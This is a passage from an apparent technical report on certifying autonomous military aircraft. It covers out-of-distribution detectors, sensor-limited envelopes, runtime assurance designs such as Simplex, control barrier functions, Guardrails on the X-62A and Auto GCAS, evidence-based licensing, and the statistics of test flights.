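| Compare the network's internal values with those for training images | The new values are far from all the old ones | Different objects can produce similar internal values |
| Have a second network compress and redraw the image | The redrawn image is a poor match | It may redraw some unfamiliar images well |
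| Run several separately trained networks | They disagree | Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake |

Each method produces a score, and engineers have to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Researchers often set this threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar images, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Rejecting the other 5 percent would be a serious problem in the field, because a camera taking ten images a second would cause 30 false alarms a minute.

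Unfamiliar images may also be rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms, so about 85 percent of its alarms are false. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but it would also delay the response. It would help less than if the detector's mistakes were independent, because consecutive images are so alike that the detector tends to repeat its mistakes.

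A detector's error rate depends heavily on which unfamiliar images researchers use to test it. A detector for a tank-recognition network may easily reject photographs of flowers but still accept a new type of vehicle or a familiar one under unfamiliar camouflage. Certifiers therefore need results for conditions just outside the envelope, such as light fog if the envelope requires clear air.

A network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly, such as a vehicle in the first snowfall the network encounters, and it may misclassify an ordinary image that triggers no alarm. An inflatable decoy may also trigger no alarm, because it looks like the tanks in the training images.

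### Conditions the system cannot measure

A limit is weak if nothing can detect that the system has crossed it. The experimental UH-1 estimated the wind from its controls and its path over the ground, but it stopped updating the estimate 50 feet above the ground. Wind often shifts near the ground, so a gust in the last 50 feet could exceed the crosswind limit without triggering an abort. People can check some conditions before takeoff, but what they learn may be out of date by the time it matters.

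Sensors can also become too inaccurate to support a limit. In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu (2021) simulated an unarmed surveillance drone that locates hostile aircraft with radar and an infrared sensor. The drone has to withdraw when a hostile aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles, though it may return later. At 10 nautical miles, it has to abandon the mission. Costello and Xu gave each sensor errors in horizontal angle, vertical angle and range, and ran all 3⁶ = 729 combinations of three sizes for each of the six errors.

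Four senior naval officers helped decide how accurate the drone's estimate had to be. The position error had to stay below 800 meters for the 20-mile decision and 400 meters for the 10-mile decision. Costello and Xu then fitted a formula that predicts the position error from the six sensor errors. To allow for mistakes in the formula, they lowered the limits on its predictions to 727 and 363 meters.

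If the standard deviation is 5 degrees for all four angle errors and 5 nautical miles for both range errors, the formula predicts a position error of about 582 meters at 20 miles and 443 meters at 10. These sensors are therefore good enough for the decision to withdraw but not for the decision to abandon the mission. If the angle errors grow to 6 degrees, the predicted error at 20 miles rises to about 809 meters, and the drone can no longer rely on either decision.

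In 25 further runs, the formula's predictions were off by up to 30 percent, but the largest mistakes all overestimated the position error, which is safer than underestimating it. Oddly, a less accurate radar range slightly improves the estimated position in the formula. This is probably because every run used the same sequence of random numbers, so the formula may partly reflect that sequence. *Refining autonomous vehicle situational awareness due to varying sensor error* (2024) also notes that the earlier work treated sensor errors as known and not random, and uses a larger data set.

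A real drone would also need to estimate the size of its sensor errors, because the formula takes them as an input. It could not measure them directly in flight, since the hostile aircraft's true position would be unknown. It could compare its radar and infrared readings, and a large disagreement would reveal a fault, but the comparison would miss an error that affects both sensors in the same way.

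The UH-1's safety pilot had to take over near trees at least twice, but the sensors were not necessarily faulty. The test team later made the helicopter wait before moving, to give its computers more time to map the surroundings, and saw no further problems with its routes. An envelope may therefore need limits on how old or incomplete the system's information can be, as well as on the sensors.

### Why an enemy will test the boundary

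An enemy, unlike the weather, has good reason to push an aircraft outside its envelope. If the aircraft responds predictably at the boundary, an enemy who learns the limits can trigger that response deliberately. The surveillance drone has to leave for good when a hostile aircraft comes within 10 nautical miles, so an enemy can end its mission just by flying that close. The helicopter that aborts a landing when a golf cart appears would presumably do the same for an enemy's truck. A few such interruptions could use up its spare fuel and force it to return without delivering the Marines' water.

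Jamming can have the same effect. If it makes the drone's position estimates too poor to trust, a cautious designer would have the drone withdraw earlier, which gives the enemy more of what it wants. If the designer has it stay instead, it might leave too late to survive.

An enemy may instead try to take the system outside its envelope without triggering any response. False satellite-navigation signals could place an aircraft's calculated position within limits when its real position is outside them. The refueling corridor and the keep-out zone around the tanker both depend on satellite navigation, so a check that used only that source would miss the deception. An independent sensor, such as one that measures the distance to the tanker directly, would make the deception harder.

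Armed forces can keep the exact limits secret, but an enemy who watches enough flights may work them out. Engineers can also give the aircraft several possible responses, such as moving to another orbit instead of going home. That makes the aircraft harder to manipulate, but certifiers then need evidence that each response is safe.

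## Enforcing safety limits during operation

An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to keep it inside its performance envelope, but runtime assurance can enforce the limits by overriding the main controller. The main controller can then be a neural network too large to verify, provided that the software that overrides it is simple enough to prove correct or test thoroughly.

### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is Simplex, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade a control system while it is running. A new controller may perform better than the old one but contain hidden faults, so the old one stays ready to take over. The design has four parts:

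- The main controller performs the task. Nobody has to trust it.
- The monitor compares the system's state with its limits.
- The switch determines which controller's commands reach the vehicle.
- The backup controller is simple and trusted. It keeps the vehicle safe but may not finish the task.

The Navy's refueling proposals follow this pattern, and the untrusted part is the neural network that locates the drogue. Backing away from a tanker is much easier than connecting to one, so the backup software can be much simpler than the software it replaces.

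### Acting before the limit

Deciding when to switch controllers is hard because the monitor must act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Checking only that the main controller's next command breaks no limit is not enough, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show with a three-state example in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. The main controller moves the system from the first state to the second, which breaks no limit, but from the second state both controllers lead to the third, which is unsafe. A monitor that looks one step ahead permits the first move and cannot prevent the second. Looking ten steps ahead fails in the same way if a violation becomes unavoidable eleven steps before it occurs.

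Aircraft get into this position because of their momentum. Suppose an aircraft has to stay above a minimum altitude, or floor, and is descending at 100 meters per second. The backup controller can pull up hard enough to reduce the rate of descent by 20 meters per second every second. Leveling off takes 5 seconds, and the aircraft loses this much height:

v² / 2a = 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 meters

If the computers and control surfaces take half a second to respond, the aircraft descends another 50 meters before it starts to level off. The monitor therefore has to act at least 300 meters above the floor to keep the aircraft from dropping below it.

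| Rate of descent (m/s) | Lost during the delay (m) | Lost while leveling off (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| 150 | 75 | 562.5 | 637.5 |

The safe set consists of all the states from which the aircraft can still avoid breaking the limit. Here, the aircraft is in the safe set when its height above the floor is at least the total in the last column. At 200 meters above the floor, it is inside the safe set if it is descending at 50 meters per second and outside if it is descending at 100. It has not yet broken the limit at either speed, but at 100 meters per second it soon will, whatever the backup controller does.

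Miller and colleagues call this a recoverable set and define it by two conditions: no state in the set breaks a limit, and the backup controller keeps the system in the set from any starting state in it. If the monitor rejects every command that would take the system out of the set, the system stays safe forever. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the proof of the drone's radio-link rule.

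The monitor also has to allow for what the main controller might do during the delay. If the controller pushes the nose down, the aircraft could be descending at 110 meters per second by the time the backup takes over. It would then need 355 meters of altitude in total, and a monitor that had allowed 300 would let it go 55 meters too low.

A monitor that acts early may interrupt a main controller that would have recovered by itself. The weaker the backup controller, the earlier it must act. If the backup could decelerate at only 10 meters per second squared, it would have to take over at 550 meters above the floor. To reduce unnecessary interruptions, Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when to switch. In their simulations of vehicles following one another, collisions sometimes occurred with monitors that only looked ahead, but never with the trained network, which often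 let the main controller operate more than 50 percent longer. However, their safety theorem applies to the best possible switching policy, which training did not always find. A certifier would also have a second network to verify, and even the one for a single car following another had more than 500,000 adjustable parameters.

### Filters and control barrier functions

A Simplex switch transfers full control to a backup controller. This suits an emergency, but the backup could repeatedly interrupt an aircraft whose task takes it along the edge of restricted airspace. A filter instead changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires.

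Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Take the height above the floor as a first attempt at h. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

which means that the margin can shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If α is 0.2 per second, an aircraft 500 meters above the floor may descend at up to 100 meters per second. At 100 meters it may descend at 20, and at the floor it may not descend at all. When the main controller's command breaks the rule, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the closest command that obeys it.

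An aircraft that descends as fast as this rule permits has to decelerate at α times its speed. At 100 meters per second, that is 20 meters per second squared, the most this aircraft can do. If the engineers raised α to 0.5 so that the aircraft could fly closer to the floor, the rule would permit a descent at 100 meters per second until the aircraft was 200 meters above the floor, then require a deceleration of 50 meters per second squared. The aircraft couldn't slow down that fast and would go through the floor. Height alone is therefore not always a valid barrier function, and engineers have to build the aircraft's physical limits into h.

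*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tried such a filter in a simulation of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomy software. A neural network was the main controller. The study left handling the limits on the aircraft's controls to future work and suggested doing so by predicting the result of a backup maneuver.

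### Guardrails on a fighter jet

A system called Guardrails enforces safety limits during operation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe its design and its flight tests on the X-62A in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. To their knowledge, the tests were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

The backup maneuver is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without climbing or descending. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if this maneuver began now. Let x be the aircraft's present state, m its margin to the nearest limit, and φ(s, x) the state it would reach after s seconds of the maneuver. The predicted margin is:

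h(x) = min{ smallest m(φ(s, x)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ T, b(φ(T, x)) }

The first term is the smallest margin during the T-second maneuver. The second term, b, is evaluated at the end of the maneuver and is zero or more if the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe from there indefinitely. In the earlier example, an aircraft 400 meters above the floor and descending at 100 meters per second has a present margin of 400 meters. If it pulled up at once, it would level off 150 meters above the floor, so its predicted margin is only 150 meters.

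Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

The weight λ is close to 0 when the predicted margin is large and reaches 1 when it is zero. The constant β sets how close to the limit the change happens. Suppose β is 0.01 per meter, the pilot is pushing the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, and the backup controller calls for 2 g to pull up:

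| Predicted margin (m) | Weight of the backup command | Resulting command (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.86 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

Guardrails needs only the value of h, not how h changes with each of the aircraft's eight state variables, so it takes much less computation than the usual optimization.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the Air Force's Test Pilot School from September 9 to 20, 2024. They completed 14 test points in five flights and report success on all of them. A human pilot, not an AI, supplied the commands and on several tests tried to break the limits. In one test, the jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly past both limits and failed, although λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. In other tests, the pilot flew at a geofence, a software-defined boundary around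 permitted airspace, and Guardrails turned the jet to fly along it.

The measured load factor, the force on the aircraft and pilot in multiples of gravity, exceeded its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. Guardrails kept its commands within those limits even when the pilot pulled for far more, but the model treats the aircraft's response as a simple lag that never overshoots, and the real response is more complicated. Engineers could allow for the overshoot by setting the commanded limit a little below the true one.

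The jet also bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against the floor, because λ kept rising and falling. Giving the backup controller more weight would reduce the bouncing but take more control from the pilot. Near the floor, Guardrails began to intervene earlier than Singletary and colleagues wanted.

Fourteen successes alone are consistent with a failure rate as high as 19 percent, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics. The mathematical guarantee holds for a simplified model that treats the jet as a point and ignores wind. The flights are good evidence that the model was accurate enough in the conditions of those two weeks. They are weaker evidence about AI, since a neural network could issue combinations of commands that no test pilot would think of. Singletary heads a company that develops this technology commercially, so independent tests would be valuable.

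### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Runtime assurance has a long operational record with human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains that the system predicts the jet's path from satellite navigation and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the jet is about to crash and the pilot does not respond to a warning, the system rolls the jet upright, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot.

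In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet, and would have hit the ground less than four seconds later if Auto GCAS had not pulled it up.

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave these figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), and they also appear on Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* page. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so it has already saved more people than predicted.

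Deciding what counts as a save is partly a matter of judgment, because nobody can be certain what the pilot would have done otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three more saves on the F-22, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one disputed case, the software only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft. In the other, over the Pacific in 2021, the jet was diving at about 800 miles per hour when the software took over at 4,520 feet. The jet descended another 2,790 feet, to 1,730 feet, before it recovered. Calculating the system's success rate would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent.

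The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or disturb pilots who are flying low on purpose. Otherwise, pilots might stop trusting it. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 recoveries with 95 percent confidence.

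Testers of a similar system for the Marine Corps' older F/A-18s put considerable effort into preventing unnecessary interventions. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) describes 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 to check that the system would not give false warnings or take over when it shouldn't. In the last phase, testers flew maneuvers such as low-angle strafing runs and found only minor anomalies. The Marines planned to field the system in early 2026. According to Aviation Week, the Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

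Auto GCAS has several advantages that other monitors may lack. The limit is easy to state, the ground does not move, and pulling up is almost always the better choice when a crash is imminent. The main controller it monitors is also a trained human pilot, who seldom needs it to intervene.

### A network that steers a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration whose main component was a neural network. The network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centerline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering relied on this estimate.

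Three conventional monitors measured the same distance in other ways. One used satellite navigation, another looked for the painted line with ordinary image-processing software, and the third added up measured accelerations. A selector used whichever had the highest confidence. The software commanded the aircraft to slow down or halt if it was off course or the monitors predicted it soon would be. Slowing down gave the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume normal speed.

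To provoke failures, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

The inertial monitor, which adds up accelerations, is useful only briefly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 meters per second squared becomes a position error of 2 meters after 20 seconds and 18 meters after a minute. The software therefore used it only when the other two were unavailable.

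The demonstration succeeded partly because satellite navigation can measure an aircraft's distance from a known centerline without a neural network. The team preferred that measurement whenever it was available. Many tasks have no such independent measurement, and Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

### Meeting the airworthiness criteria

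Certifiers need a way to give credit for this kind of protection. The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to bound the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft with complex functions, including learned ones. Cofer says the goal is for the Federal Aviation Administration to accept monitors built to this standard, so developers can change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft.

The US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, implicitly assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined how a neural network behind a barrier-function filter could satisfy it anyway. They studied an abstract design, not a particular aircraft, and looked at the two sections of the handbook on system safety and software. They found two criteria that the network would make especially difficult to satisfy by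 the usual methods:

| Criterion | What it requires | How far the filter helps |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | Show that the software does not contribute to hazardous events | Partly, because it covers only hazards that the filter's limits prevent |
| 15.2.3 | Have a plan for verifying all the system's functions | Fully, according to the study |

The central argument of the assurance case proposed for these criteria is that every command passes through the filter, which releases only commands that keep the aircraft within its limits. If the aircraft is in the safe set now, some permitted command will keep it there at the next step.

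This argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical derivations, comparisons with more detailed simulations, measurements of delays, expert reviews, and an authority's signed confirmation that the limits are the right ones. Engineers would need all of this for the filter, but they would need far more to verify a large network in every situation.

Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyze other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems engineering and the behavior of the controls. Their study therefore offers a plausible way to satisfy two criteria, but it does not show that an aircraft with such a network would meet all the handbook's criteria.

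### What the main controller still has to do well

Under runtime assurance, the main controller needs almost no verification for the limits that the monitor enforces, because the proof of safety does not depend on the controller's purpose, training or quality. Supporters sometimes suggest that the controller therefore needs no verification, but Rowanhill and colleagues keep it in their argument and replace the properties that engineers must verify in it with a simpler set.

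Even the Guardrails theorem assumes that a small change in the aircraft's state produces only a proportionally small change in the main controller's command. A network of ReLUs satisfies this, but a program that jumps between "turn left" and "turn right" does not. The engineers would have to check how abrupt commands affect the guarantee.

The main controller's quality also affects the accident rate, because no backup is perfect. Suppose the backup fails once in 10,000 activations. If the main controller needs the backup once in 1,000 flight hours, the system will average one accident in 10 million hours. With the same monitor and backup, a main controller that needs the backup ten times an hour will average one accident in 1,000 hours.

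A poor main controller can also be safe but useless. If a reconnaissance aircraft's main controller triggers an intervention every 10 minutes on average, and interventions occur at random, the aircraft has only a 5 percent chance of completing a 30-minute search without one. The commander needs evidence that the aircraft will do its job, which has to come from tests of the main controller.

The main controller must not be able to disable its monitor. If both run on one computer, a fault in the controller's software could use up the memory or processing time that the monitor needs. Engineers can prevent this by running the monitor on a separate computer or by isolating the two programs with a verified kernel such as seL4.

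### Wrong data and wrong models

A monitor can work correctly and still let the aircraft break a limit if its sensor data is wrong. If the descending aircraft's altitude reading is 30 meters too high, the aircraft levels off 30 meters below the floor. If its sensors report a descent rate of 100 meters per second when the true rate is 105, it needs 328 meters to level off instead of 300.

When engineers know how large sensor errors can be, the monitor can check every state consistent with the readings and intervene if any of them is outside the safe set. The larger the possible error, the earlier the monitor intervenes. This does not protect against errors beyond the assumed range, such as those caused by a false satellite-navigation signal.

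Using the same information for the main controller and the monitor is especially risky. The experimental UH-1 helicopter nearly flew into trees because its internal picture of the surroundings was wrong. A monitor that relied on that picture would have approved the route. Auto GCAS has a similar weakness, since it cannot avoid a tower that is missing from its terrain database. An independent sensor would help, unless the same conditions also caused errors in its readings.

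Models of the vehicle can also be wrong. If damage or extra weight reduces the example aircraft's deceleration from 20 to 16 meters per second squared, the aircraft needs 362.5 meters to level off, so a monitor that allows only 300 meters acts too late.

Wind can have a larger effect. A jet's turning radius in level flight is V² / (g tan φ), where V is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is now the bank angle. At 200 meters per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2,350 meters. A jet flying straight at a geofence therefore has to start turning at least that far away, even ignoring the time it takes to bank. A wind of 20 meters per second toward the fence would carry it roughly another 380 meters. If the monitor's calculations left out wind, its margin would have to include that distance, or the jet could cross the boundary during its backup maneuver.

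The Guardrails model also does not predict changes in speed, and the jet lost speed quickly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

### Proving the monitor

The safety argument now rests on the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, so these need the strongest evidence. Engineers can use model checking and theorem proving to verify those that are conventional software. In the taxiing demonstration, the Collins team used formal specifications to generate the code, with proofs of correctness, that selected a monitor and commanded the aircraft to slow or halt.

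A proof that a safety monitor is correct may cover only its logic. If the monitor predicts a backup maneuver, it also relies on a model of the aircraft and has to finish its calculation on time. An aircraft descending at 100 meters per second loses another 10 meters of altitude if the calculation takes an extra tenth of a second. Testers also need to activate the backup controller in many different states, including some that the main controller would rarely enter, so that its first use in those states isn't during an emergency.

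### Limits that conflict

A vehicle usually has several limits, and it may be unable to satisfy them all at once even if it can satisfy each separately. In one Guardrails test, the jet banked to 75 degrees beside the geofence. To hold its altitude at that angle, it needed a load factor of 1/cos 75°, or 3.9 g, just below its limit of 4 g. At 76 degrees it would have needed 4.1 g. If the jet had needed a tighter turn to stay inside the fence, it could have stayed above the altitude floor or within the load limit, but not both.

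At 200 meters per second, the tightest level turn within 4 g has a radius of about 1,050 meters. In a corridor 1,500 meters wide between two geofences, the jet could fly straight without breaking any limit, but it could not turn around. If the corridor came to a dead end, the filter would have no safe command left. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore require a mathematical demonstration that the filter can satisfy all the limits together.

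Guardrails combines its limits by using the smallest margin, so its prediction would detect a corridor that is too narrow for the backup turn. Someone still has to decide beforehand which limit the aircraft should break first when it cannot satisfy them all. The Auto GCAS developers did this with their ordered list of requirements. An uncrewed aircraft might reasonably have a different order, since it has no pilot whom a high load factor could injure.

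### Decisions without a simple monitor

Runtime assurance works best when the monitor can measure the danger directly and the backup can bring the system to a safe state. Target identification may meet neither condition. An altimeter can show that an aircraft is too low, but no comparable instrument can show that a vehicle in an image is a civilian truck. A monitor that checked a network's identifications would have to recognize vehicles itself, which would make it about as hard to verify as the network.

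A second network can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each network labels one civilian truck in 100 as a military vehicle. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel only one truck in 10,000. But networks trained on similar images tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much closer to one in 100. Both might also misclassify an inflatable decoy. A different type of sensor, such as one that detects engine heat, would probably help more than another network that uses the same camera.

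Conventional monitors can still block the use of a weapon outside a permitted area, after a set time or without an operator's authorization. These checks are simple enough to prove correct, and they reduce the number of people whom a wrong identification could endanger. They do not distinguish soldiers from civilians inside the permitted area.

There may also be no safe fallback action. Holding fire is usually harmless for an aircraft looking for tanks, since the worst result may be a missed target. For a ship under missile attack, however, holding fire can mean losing the ship, while firing at a misidentified airliner would kill everyone aboard. There may be only seconds to ask an operator.

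Fallbacks in motion control can also be unsafe in some situations. Halting on a runway is dangerous if another aircraft is about to land there. A 180-degree turn is a sensible backup for a jet alone over a test range, but it could cause a collision in a formation. Singletary and colleagues leave avoidance of other aircraft to future work. A certifying authority that accepts a fallback therefore has to specify when it is safe, and may have to exclude missions with no safe fallback.

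## Licensing a system for specified missions and conditions

A license includes a performance envelope and also names the missions a system may perform and the people who must supervise it. Tate and colleagues worked out this approach for military systems in a 2016 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and call it evidence-based licensure.

### How evidence leads to a license

Future users first state what the system must dependably do and in which conditions. Engineers write an assurance case for each claim. The licensing authority then decides whether the cases together justify using the system for a given mission in given conditions. For conventional equipment, the authority mainly needs to know that the machine carries out commands faithfully. An autonomous system must also generate the right commands itself, in time, while people and other machines around it make their own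 decisions.

Tate and colleagues accept many kinds of evidence. For a reconnaissance drone, the file might contain:

| Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the design | The software never commands a height below the minimum |
| Test results | Several thousand flights without a collision |
| Comparison with predicted or ideal behavior | The drone's routes stay close to those a normative oracle prefers |
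| Earlier certification of a related claim | Another drone already uses the same certified obstacle detector |
| Operational history in similar conditions | A year of field use over similar terrain |
| The developer's record | The same company's route planner has worked well in other aircraft |

The different kinds of evidence for a license can't be measured in a common unit. A proof covers every case of one narrow claim, while a developer's good record bears on the whole system but proves little about any part of it. Tate and colleagues would prefer the licensing authority to reach a numerical degree of confidence, but they found few concrete methods for combining such mixed evidence or for licensing a whole system based on approvals of its parts. The authority therefore has to judge how much weight to give each item.

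Much of the evidence would come from a virtual testbed, which runs the system's real code in a simulated environment. Engineers can start with one component, such as the drone's route planner, by giving it perfectly accurate obstacle positions and checking its routes. They then connect the real perception software, which has to find the obstacles in simulated images. If the drone then starts hitting trees, the perception software is the likely cause. Later they add the flight computer and people who play the operators and the enemy. Finally, they fly the same code on real aircraft.

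The testbed can be wrong too. If its oracle scores a dangerously low pass as acceptable, it will give good marks to every drone that flies that low. Tate and colleagues expected that checking the testbed would itself be hard, and they concluded in 2016 that nobody could build one without more research.

### A drone licensed in stages

The main example is a drone that plans its own path to a target that its operators want to observe. Tests show that wind is its main weakness. Strong wind pushes the drone off its path and makes its estimates of its speed less accurate, which is dangerous near trees, buildings and power lines. The authority first licenses the drone for light wind over flat terrain. Later licenses add stronger wind or obstacles, but not both together, and the last allows general use.

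A hypothetical example shows why the combination needs its own approval. Suppose the drone plans to pass obstacles at a distance of 8 meters. Light wind pushes it up to 2 meters off course, but strong wind pushes it up to 10, so it could hit an obstacle.

| Wind | Terrain | Largest drift | Room to drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Flat | 2 m | Unlimited | Safe |
| Strong | Flat | 10 m | Unlimited | Safe |
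| Light | Obstacles | 2 m | 8 m | Safe |
| Strong | Obstacles | 10 m | 8 m | Possible collision |

The drone could fly thousands of times in each of the three safe combinations and still hit a tree on its first windy day in a forest. Testers would have no warning of this if they recorded only whether the drone collided. They could predict the risk by measuring its drift in wind over open ground, because it drifts 10 meters and has only 8 meters of room in the forest.

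A license has to cover enough missions to be useful. Suppose the wind is light on 60 percent of days where the drone will serve, and 30 percent of missions are over flat terrain. If wind and terrain are unrelated, a first license limited to light wind and flat terrain covers 18 percent of missions. Adding strong wind over flat terrain raises this to 30 percent, while adding obstacles in light wind raises it to 60 percent. The commander would probably want the obstacle tests first, even if they are harder. Records from licensed flights can then support the application for the next stage.

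How far those records apply to new conditions depends on why the drone succeeded. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, illustrates this with a vehicle that hits a tree. It may have failed to see the tree, to recognize it as a tree, to register that trees are impassable, or to plan a way around it. It may also have hit the tree deliberately to avoid something worse. Each cause calls for a different repair, so testers need instruments that record the system's internal steps. Tate argues that certifiers can trust a system in untested situations if it consistently does the right thing for the right reasons. Those reasons are easier to check in software with separate stages for seeing, mapping and planning than in one large network that turns images directly into steering. Even with separate stages, sound reasoning in a thousand tested situations is good evidence of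 how the system will handle similar ones, but weaker evidence of how it will handle a new kind of obstacle.

### Who grants the license

Tate assigns the decision to a certifying authority and notes that the US military already has bodies that work much like one, including the Joint Services-Software Safety Authorities and the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group. Their work is largely separate from the rest of development and testing, however, and Tate expects integrating it to be a major cultural and organizational challenge.

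An authority can only license systems it knows about. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programs to report whether they involved AI, and not one replied, although the center itself had counted several hundred that did. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another IDA study, use this example to show that testers badly need a workable definition. They also report that companies have already kept testers from examining several systems, whose decisions could otherwise have been inspected, by claiming that the software was proprietary. A purchasing contract therefore has to secure access to the software and its data long before anyone applies for a license.

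### Licensing people and machines together

The same drone can be safe with one crew and unsafe with another, so a license may have to cover the drone and crew together. Tate compares this with driving, which is allowed only within the limits of both the car's roadworthiness certificate and the driver's license.

Suppose the drone alone makes a dangerous mistake on one flight in 200, and the authority requires fewer than one in 1,000. An operator who watches a single drone catches nine mistakes out of ten, which reduces the rate to one in 2,000. An operator who watches six drones catches only half, so the rate is one in 400. The authority could license the drone if each one has its own operator, but not if one operator watches six. The license would also have to specify the operator's training and display. The tests need ordinary operators, because the engineers who built the drone know when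 to distrust it. Even then, an operator who has watched hundreds of uneventful flights may start to check less carefully.

Tate and colleagues suggest licensing a system's modes, from remote control to full autonomy, at different times. Success in the easier modes then adds evidence for the harder ones. They borrow from Coactive Design, a method for planning how people and robots share work, and expect the most dependable arrangement to lie between the least and most autonomy.

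Human supervisors also make mistakes. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, saw accidents caused by miscommunication between people and machines during her nine years as a US Navy pilot, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes how a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates. To help in such a case, a license would have to cover how people choose and check the coordinates as well as the satellite-guided bomb itself.

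### How many trials a license takes

Suppose the authority will license the drone for one combination of wind and terrain only if it fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000. A drone that fails exactly that often completes n flights without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, testers need enough flights to make this probability 5 percent or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

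They therefore need 2,995 flights without a failure. At ten flights a day, that takes about 300 days. If one flight fails, the total rises to about 4,740 flights.

A good drone can fail this test. One that is twice as reliable as required, with one failure in 2,000 flights, has a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. Even a drone ten times as reliable as required has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once. Developers who want to pass need a drone far more reliable than required, or a budget for many more flights.

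Testing each of the four combinations of wind and terrain separately takes 4 × 2,995 = 11,980 flights, or more than three years at ten flights a day. To spread 2,995 flights across all four instead, about 749 each, testers would have to assume that the drone is equally reliable in each. A drone that fails once in 250 flights in strong wind among obstacles, and never in the other three combinations, also averages one failure in 1,000. Even without a failure, 749 flights in strong wind among obstacles would rule out only failure rates above about one in 250, so they would not justify a license for those conditions.

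The calculation assumes that the flights are independent and representative of the licensed missions. A hundred passes beside the same tree on one calm afternoon are closer to one independent trial than to a hundred. If a fifth of real missions take place in rain and none of the tests do, the tests provide no direct evidence about that fifth, however many flights they include. Representative testing is harder still against an enemy, because testers cannot sample tactics that the enemy has not invented yet.

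Requirements per flight hour can be much stricter. If each of the drone's flights lasts two hours, one failure in 1,000 flights is 50 failures per 100,000 hours, while an hourly requirement may allow fewer than one. To show fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours with the same confidence, testers need about 300,000 failure-free hours. That would take one aircraft 34 years of nonstop flying, or 20 aircraft 15 years if each flew 1,000 hours a year.

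### Failures too rare to test for

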